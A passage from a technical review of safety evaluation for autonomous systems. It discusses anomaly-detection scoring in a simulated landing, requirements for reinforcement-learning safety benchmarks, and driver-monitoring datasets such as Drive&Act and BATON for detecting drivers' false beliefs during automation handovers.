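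PEDM was also very slow to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to any normal flight held back for calibration, so it raised few alarms, true or false. When every movement was enlarged, a detector based on simple statistics of recent readings scored nearly as well (0.899) and raised its alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM. PEDM might do much better with a lower threshold, but the experiment did not include one. A short delay also does not show that a detector works. For the main-engine disturbance, the fastest detector scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so its alarms probably had little to do with the disturbance.

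The study also shows that the usual way of scoring can overstate how well a detector works. A flight changes as it goes on, so a detector's output may rise towards the end even when nothing is wrong. One detector scored 0.90 when the researchers compared the disturbed part of each flight with the part before it, but 0.54 when they compared it with the same moments of an undisturbed flight. Any benchmark that uses recordings over time should make the second comparison.

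The main results for enlarged movement come from a disturbance that made each movement 2.2 times its normal size. PEDM's score fell from 0.93 to 0.61 when movements were only 15 percent larger than normal. As with ACDC's thick fog, testing only the strong version would make a detector look much better than it is. Whether a detector needs to catch the weak version depends on whether the controller can cope with it, but the published results do not include how often the spacecraft crashed.

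Adding disturbances to the record after the flight is less realistic than it seems, because the controller flew with correct readings. In a real flight, the controller would act on the corrupted readings, and its mistakes would affect the rest of the flight. Those mistakes might make the fault easier to notice, but they might also cause a crash before the alarm.

### What a reinforcement-learning benchmark should contain

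The National Academies describe two stages of collecting data for a controller. People first operate the system by hand to provide examples of good trajectories. One or more early controllers then operate it to add variety, if necessary on a special test range or in a detailed simulation. Both stages matter because skilled operators rarely get into trouble, so their trajectories alone may include no skids from which a controller could learn to recover. A public benchmark should include recordings from both stages, labelled by who or what was in control.

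The simulator should record what happened at each unsafe step, including the speed of any collision and what the robot hit, so that users can assign their own severities. The benchmark should set separate limits for minor and severe events. The limit for severe events should cap the probability that an episode contains at least one, because an average over episodes can hide a severe event among many harmless ones. Results should also include the reward, because a robot can score well on safety by never moving.

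Disturbances should happen while the controller is operating, start at unpredictable times and come in several strengths. They should include sensor and motor faults as well as changes in the physics, and some should be harmless. The benchmark also has to specify a fallback, so that it can measure how many accidents the controller, detector and fallback together prevent, and how often they interrupt the task unnecessarily. Some episodes should be long enough for an unstable controller's small wobbles to grow.

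The hardest requirement is checking the simulator against the real system. The National Academies describe a robot whose success at grasping objects dropped drastically after changes to the scene or to the shape of its gripper. Small errors in how a simulator models such details can cause the same drop in performance, and a controller that has practised millions of times may have learned to exploit them.

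One way to check a simulator is to record the commands sent to a real machine, give the simulator the same commands, and compare the resulting movements. In a hypothetical example, a simulated car stops at least 1 metre short of a pedestrian in every test, but real cars need up to 2 metres more than the simulator predicts. The perfect score would not show that the real car is safe, however many episodes it was based on. The benchmark should publish the simulator's errors for each scenario, and a controller should pass only if it would still be safe with the largest error added.

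Engineers can't stage enough real crashes to confirm a very low crash rate directly, but they can safely measure braking distances, tyre grip and sensor delays thousands of times. A simulator that gets these wrong will also get the crash rate wrong. The separate test team that the National Academies recommend should take these measurements on its own machines, in conditions that the simulator's makers did not choose.

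## Driver-monitoring datasets: benchmarks for user modelling

A driver's false belief can cause a crash even when the car works as designed. If the driver wrongly thinks the car is steering, nobody is steering. If the driver wrongly thinks the car has stopped steering, they may pull the wheel against it. A user model has to detect such a mistake early enough for the car to correct it.

A dataset for user modelling can record what drivers do, where they look and what they believe. Cameras and pedal sensors can record actions, and eye trackers can record gaze. Researchers have to ask drivers about their beliefs or infer them, because no sensor records them directly. These beliefs may be about the surroundings, such as whether a motorcycle is in the next lane, or about the car itself, such as whether it is steering. Most public driver-monitoring datasets record actions, some record gaze, and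 very few record beliefs.

### A handover second by second

Suppose that a car on a motorway at 108 km/h is steering and controlling its speed, while the driver watches the road with one hand resting on the wheel. The car then hands the steering back. (The example is invented.)

| Time | What the car does | What the driver believes | What a cabin camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | steers and controls speed | the car is steering | eyes on the road, hand resting on the wheel |
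| 3 s | sounds a chime to warn that steering will stop in 5 seconds | the chime was a text message, and the car is steering | a glance at the dashboard |
| 8 s | stops steering but still controls speed | the car is steering | eyes on the road, hand resting on the wheel |
| 9.6 s | drifts across the lane marking | the car is steering | eyes on the road, hand resting on the wheel |
| 10.5 s | still controls only speed | the car has stopped steering | the driver grips and turns the wheel |

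The driver's belief becomes false at 8 seconds, when the car changes without the driver updating that belief. If the car is pointing 1 degree away from the lane direction at that moment, it moves sideways at about 0.5 metres per second. With 0.85 metres of space on each side, it reaches the lane marking 1.6 seconds later.

The camera image is the same at 0 and 8 seconds, so a program that classifies posture and gaze would treat the two moments alike. A better user model would use the car's record of the chime. A driver who had understood the warning would probably have tightened their grip, and this one did not. The car would then have almost five seconds to repeat the warning in plain words.

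### Drive&Act: twelve hours of distracted drivers

*Drive&Act* is one of the best-documented public datasets of drivers. Martin, Roitberg and colleagues (2019) filmed 15 people in a simulator built around a real Audi A3, because they considered it unsafe to distract drivers on a road or even a test track. Each person completed two sessions of about 24 minutes and worked through twelve tasks, such as looking up the weather on a laptop and sending it by text message. The simulated car did most of the driving, but four times per session the driver received an unexpected takeover request and then drove manually for at least a minute.

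Five near-infrared cameras, which also work at night, and a Kinect depth camera filmed the cabin from six positions. Software estimated the positions of 13 body joints and the direction of the head. A human annotator labelled the video at three levels of detail, using 83 labels in all. The scores below are for the best program Martin and colleagues tested at each level, before they combined cameras.

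| Level | Labels | Example | Best score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 12 | reading a newspaper | 35.5% | 8.3% |
| Activity | 34 | opening a bottle | 65.0% | 2.9% |
| Basic action | 6 actions, 17 objects, 14 locations | reaching for a jacket on the back seat | 12.1% (all three right) | 0.3% |

The models labelled clips of up to three seconds. The researchers trained them on ten of the drivers, tuned them on two more and tested them on the other three, and they split the drivers this way three times. The score is the average of the accuracies for each label, so the 2,797 clips of "sitting still" count no more than the 19 of "taking laptop from backpack".

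Progress since 2019 has been slower than it looks. *Mixture-of-Modality-Experts with Holistic Token Learning for Fine-Grained Multimodal Visual Analytics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 83.9 percent over all activity clips. Its comparison table lists 65.0 percent for a 2019 model in the same column, but that figure is an average over labels. The average over labels, with the same three kinds of Kinect image, rose from 68.5 percent in 2019 to 73.8 percent.

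Three test drivers is also a very small sample. The new program's accuracy over all clips was 88.4 percent on one split of the drivers and 80.6 percent on another, a larger difference than seven years of work made to the average over labels. A program that made no mistakes with three drivers could still fail with up to 63 percent of other drivers, at 95 percent confidence.

Moving the camera makes a large difference too. A model trained and tested on one near-infrared camera classified 65 percent of the validation clips correctly. A model trained on the Kinect's infrared images, from the same side of the cabin, classified 27 percent correctly when tested on the near-infrared camera, the best result for any change of camera. A carmaker that mounts its camera elsewhere would therefore need new recordings.

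Drive&Act records actions in great detail but gaze only roughly, through the direction of the head. It also records whether the car or the driver was steering and when each of about 120 takeover requests came. A user model has to compare these facts with what the driver believed, but the dataset has no labels for beliefs. A driver who is "sitting still", for example, may be following the traffic closely or may have missed a request to take over.

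Newer datasets of this type are larger or add other kinds of label. *DAOS* (2026) has more than 74 hours of video and 36 detailed activities, and *AIDE* (2023) adds the driver's emotions and the traffic outside. These datasets should help programs recognise that a driver is holding a phone, but better phone recognition will not show whether the driver knows that the car has stopped steering.

### Predicting takeovers on real roads

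*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a program can tell that a driver is about to take over from a driver-assistance system. A program that could do this would have learned something about the driver's state of mind. The dataset contains 205 hours of everyday driving by 173 volunteers whose cars have these systems, with video of the road and the cabin, pedal and steering signals, radar, and the output of driver-monitoring software. The benchmark uses a fixed subset with 1,793 takeovers and tests programs on drivers who are not in the training data.

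Drivers take over by braking, accelerating or turning the wheel, and the sensors register this slightly before the automation switches off. A program can therefore seem to predict a takeover when it has only detected that the driver is already braking. Wang and colleagues distinguish prediction from detection with a second test, in which they hide the pedal and steering signals and end each clip at least a second before the driver acts. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, as for SegmentMeIfYouCan.

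| Test | Guessing | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pedal and steering signals available | 0.120 | 0.514 |
| Signals hidden, clip ends before the driver acts | 0.035 | 0.070 |

At a threshold allowing one false alarm per hour, the best program caught 28 percent of takeovers in the easier test and at most 2 percent in the harder one. Giving programs 30 to 60 seconds of recording instead of five did not help. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signals contain little advance information about takeovers, and that more detailed measurements of gaze or of the body, such as heart rate, are the most promising addition.

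That conclusion is plausible, though the harder test has only 92 takeovers from at most 20 drivers. Some takeovers may also be impossible to predict from the driver alone, because the driver is reacting to something sudden on the road. The result is therefore stronger evidence against predicting takeovers than against estimating beliefs. Separating the two tests was still a very good idea, because a benchmark with only the easier one would have given high scores to programs that monitored the brake pedal, and people might have called this user modelling.

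A related dataset, ADAS-TO, has 15,659 clips of takeovers on real roads. The full set and a safety-critical subset are available to anyone who requests access (*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, 2026). This partly eases the shortage of public recordings of dangerous moments, but ADAS-TO has no camera facing the driver, so it does not record where the driver was looking.

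### Stopping the simulation to ask

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on around you. The best-known way to measure it is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the scene and asks the participant about it. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) explains that participants cannot prepare for the questions, and cites studies that found the technique reliable and valid. In other methods, the experimenter asks questions while the simulation runs, or participants rate their own awareness.

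*Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism* (2021) uses data from a simulator experiment in which 44 people followed a filmed drive, moving the wheel and pedals to match it, while eye-tracking glasses recorded their eye movements 60 times a second. The film paused at eight intersections so that participants could answer questions about the scene. Their answers, instead of an observer's judgement, determined whether each participant was labelled "aware" or "not aware" of each of 28 road users or other objects, which gave about 1,200 labels.

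*Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (2021) draws on an experiment in which 32 people watched 33 computer-generated clips from the driver's seat of an automated car, each 1 to 20 seconds long. In 16 of the clips, a vehicle braked so hard that the participant had to take over. After watching, participants rebuilt the traffic scene by placing the other vehicles where they remembered them. The researchers compared the number of vehicles and their distances with the true ones.

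Rebuilding the scene can reveal errors that a yes-or-no label hides. A driver may know about the lorry ahead but think it is 30 metres farther away than it is. The label would count that driver as aware, even though they may brake too late. The short clips are also realistic, since a driver who looks up from a phone may have only a few seconds to take in the traffic. The participants were much less representative, because 29 of the 32 were men and all were aged 22 to 29.

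In *Modeling Drivers’ Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gupta and colleagues collected gaze data and awareness labels from 20 people during more than 320 minutes of driving. They trained a model to estimate the driver's awareness of every object in view at once. It outperformed simple rules and earlier methods. A car could use these estimates to warn the driver about a cyclist they had missed without also alerting them to a bus they had seen.

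All three datasets measure drivers' beliefs about their surroundings, but not their beliefs about whether they or the car is steering, which is what the driver gets wrong in the handover example. Experimenters could ask about this in the same way, by freezing the simulation just after the car changes mode.

The approach also applies outside driving. A person who supervises several robots may be slow to notice that one is stuck, and slower still to understand whether it needs a new route or direct control. Researchers can time both delays in a simulated mission and test whether eye tracking can detect them.

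### Collecting data before the system exists

Misunderstandings depend on the design of the system, so designers need data on them before they finish building it. The National Academies suggest starting with a "Wizard of Oz" study, in which participants use what they believe is a working system while a hidden person operates it. For the motorway car, the hidden operator could steer a simulated car, sound the chime and stop steering at chosen moments. Designers could try three different chimes in one afternoon without writing any driving software.

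The participants also think aloud, saying what is going through their minds as they use the system. Annotators review the recordings and write down what they believe each participant knew at each moment. The National Academies call these annotations guesses. Designers then build an early version of the system, replace the hidden operator with it, and repeat the study. Each round can expose misunderstandings that the previous design did not cause.

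The National Academies also want designers to list scenarios in which the user's understanding of the world or the system could be wrong. For example, a driver might brake lightly without realising that this switches off automatic steering as well as speed control, or might switch on speed control and assume that automatic steering comes with it. Such partial modes are common. In BATON, the car controlled only the steering or only the speed for 16 percent of driving time.

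Both techniques have weaknesses. A human operator drives differently from software and makes different mistakes, so participants may develop trust that does not carry over to the real system. Thinking aloud takes some attention away from the road. People also rarely mention what they take for granted, such as a belief that the car is steering, so the transcript may omit the most dangerous false beliefs. A direct question after a pause is a better way to find them.

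### Labels that are guesses

Many datasets use observers' judgements of the driver's state instead of asking the driver. For *MAAD* (2021), annotators watched ten-second driving clips with the driver's gaze shown on the video, and judged whether the driver was aware of a marked spot. For *Driver-Net* (2025), two experts watched 540 clips of 30 drivers in a simulator and judged whether the driver was ready to take over, about two seconds after a request. These labels are easier to collect than drivers' own answers, which require interrupting the experiment. Experts may judge posture and distraction well, but they may miss that a driver who is holding the wheel and looking ahead has misunderstood the request.

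Labels based on gaze cause a subtler problem. In a hypothetical example, a driver passes 100 objects, looks at 70 of them and notices 60 of those 70, plus 10 of the other 30 through peripheral vision. If observers label an object as noticed whenever the driver looked at it, a program that applies the same rule will agree with every label but be right about the driver's awareness of only 80 of the 100 objects. It will wrongly classify as noticed all ten objects that the driver looked at but didn't notice.

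*CoCAtt* (2021) points out that the distraction labels in DR(eye)VE, a set of real drives with eye tracking, come from checking afterwards whether the driver was looking at something relevant to driving, so they do not directly show the driver's state of mind. *EyeCue* (2026) introduces CogDrive, which has 3,662 short clips from DR(eye)VE and three other datasets, labelled as attentive or distracted by a procedure derived from DR(eye)VE's labels. A program that uses gaze to predict these labels may partly be rediscovering the labelling rule. The gaze data in BDD-A, one of the other three datasets, comes from people in a laboratory who watched the video and imagined that they were driving, rather than from the driver.

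Asking the driver directly avoids this circularity but disturbs the driver. Participants cannot predict the question, but after the first pause they know that more will follow and may scan the road more carefully than usual. In the experiment with eight pauses, only the first was a complete surprise, and using only the answers from that pause would cut the roughly 1,200 labels to about 150.

The effect is worse for beliefs about the car. Once an experimenter has asked "Who is steering?", the participant will keep checking, so each person can probably give only one natural answer. By the 3/n rule, showing that a user model misses fewer than 1 percent of false beliefs requires testing it on 300 false beliefs with no misses. If one driver in ten is mistaken at the pause, the experiment needs 3,000 participants.

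### Acted distraction, visible faces and changing habits

*Synthetic Distracted Driving (SynDD2) dataset for analyzing distracted behaviors* (2022) describes how participants sat in the driver's seat while an audio player told them to perform a distracting activity or look at a particular area for a short time. This produces clean, balanced examples of each activity. But someone who picks up a phone on command is not absorbed in a message and does not wait until the road seems quiet. Drive&Act is somewhat more natural, because its drivers had real tasks to finish and decided how to do them. However, they were in a simulator, where a crash could not hurt anyone, so they may have taken more risks than they would on a road.

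Recordings on real roads avoid acted behaviour but reveal the driver's identity. Blurring the face, as companies do with pedestrians, would remove the eyes, which are the most useful part of the picture. BATON's public version replaces the cabin video with lists of numbers that a neural network computed from it, and Wang and colleagues say that nobody can turn these back into pictures. Anyone can reproduce the published results from the numbers, while the original video is available only after strict screening. This is a sensible compromise, although users of the public version cannot watch a clip to check a doubtful label or recover an eye movement that the numbers do not capture.

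Drivers' behaviour also changes as they get used to a system. Most of Drive&Act's participants finished faster in their second session because they already knew the tasks. In the handover example, a driver who has mistaken the chime for a text message will probably recognise it next time, and a driver who has heard fifty unnecessary chimes may start to ignore them. A software update that changes the chime would make old recordings of either driver less useful.

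In BATON, programs that predicted when drivers would switch the automation on scored about 0.2 higher, at around 0.46, when their training data included earlier trips by the same drivers. This suggests that drivers' habits matter, and that a user model that adapts to its driver could be much better than a general one. But all the software versions in BATON's test set also appear in its training set, so its scores do not measure how well the programs would predict after an update.

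### Requirements for a user-modelling benchmark

The benchmark should contain a precise log of what the car was doing and every message it gave, with steering and speed control recorded separately. This log is needed to check whether the driver's beliefs were true. The benchmark should also include the driver's actions and gaze, and the driver's answers to questions about the surroundings and the car. Observers' guesses can be useful for training, but the test labels should come from the drivers.

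Each participant should face few pauses, and only one question about who is steering. Some participants should drive the same route without any pauses. If these drivers look around less or react more slowly than the others, the researchers will know that the questions changed people's behaviour, and roughly by how much.

The scenarios should come from a catalogue of possible misunderstandings, each with a severity rating. Wrongly believing that the car is steering is far more dangerous on a bend than in a traffic jam. Like a novelty benchmark, the catalogue also needs harmless cases, such as a driver who looks distracted but understands the situation.

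A user model should output a probability for each belief, such as a 30 percent chance that the driver thinks the car is steering. The organisers should check the calibration of these probabilities in each scenario. They should also score how many false beliefs the model detects early enough to correct them, at a fixed number of false alarms per hour. In the handover example, an alarm at 4 seconds would be useful, but one at 9.5 seconds would be too late.

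The test drivers should not appear in the training data and should vary in age and experience with automation. A separate part of the test should follow the same people over several weeks and through at least one change to the system, to show how quickly a user model goes out of date. The organisers would need to repeat some data collection after each major redesign, which makes this benchmark more expensive to maintain than a set of runway images.

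Detecting a driver's false belief is useful only if the car can correct it. A spoken warning may confuse the driver, or arrive when the driver needs to concentrate. Recordings cannot show how a driver would have responded to a different message, so the final test needs new participants in a simulator, with the user model switched on for half of them. The organisers can then compare how often each group makes the wrong decision.
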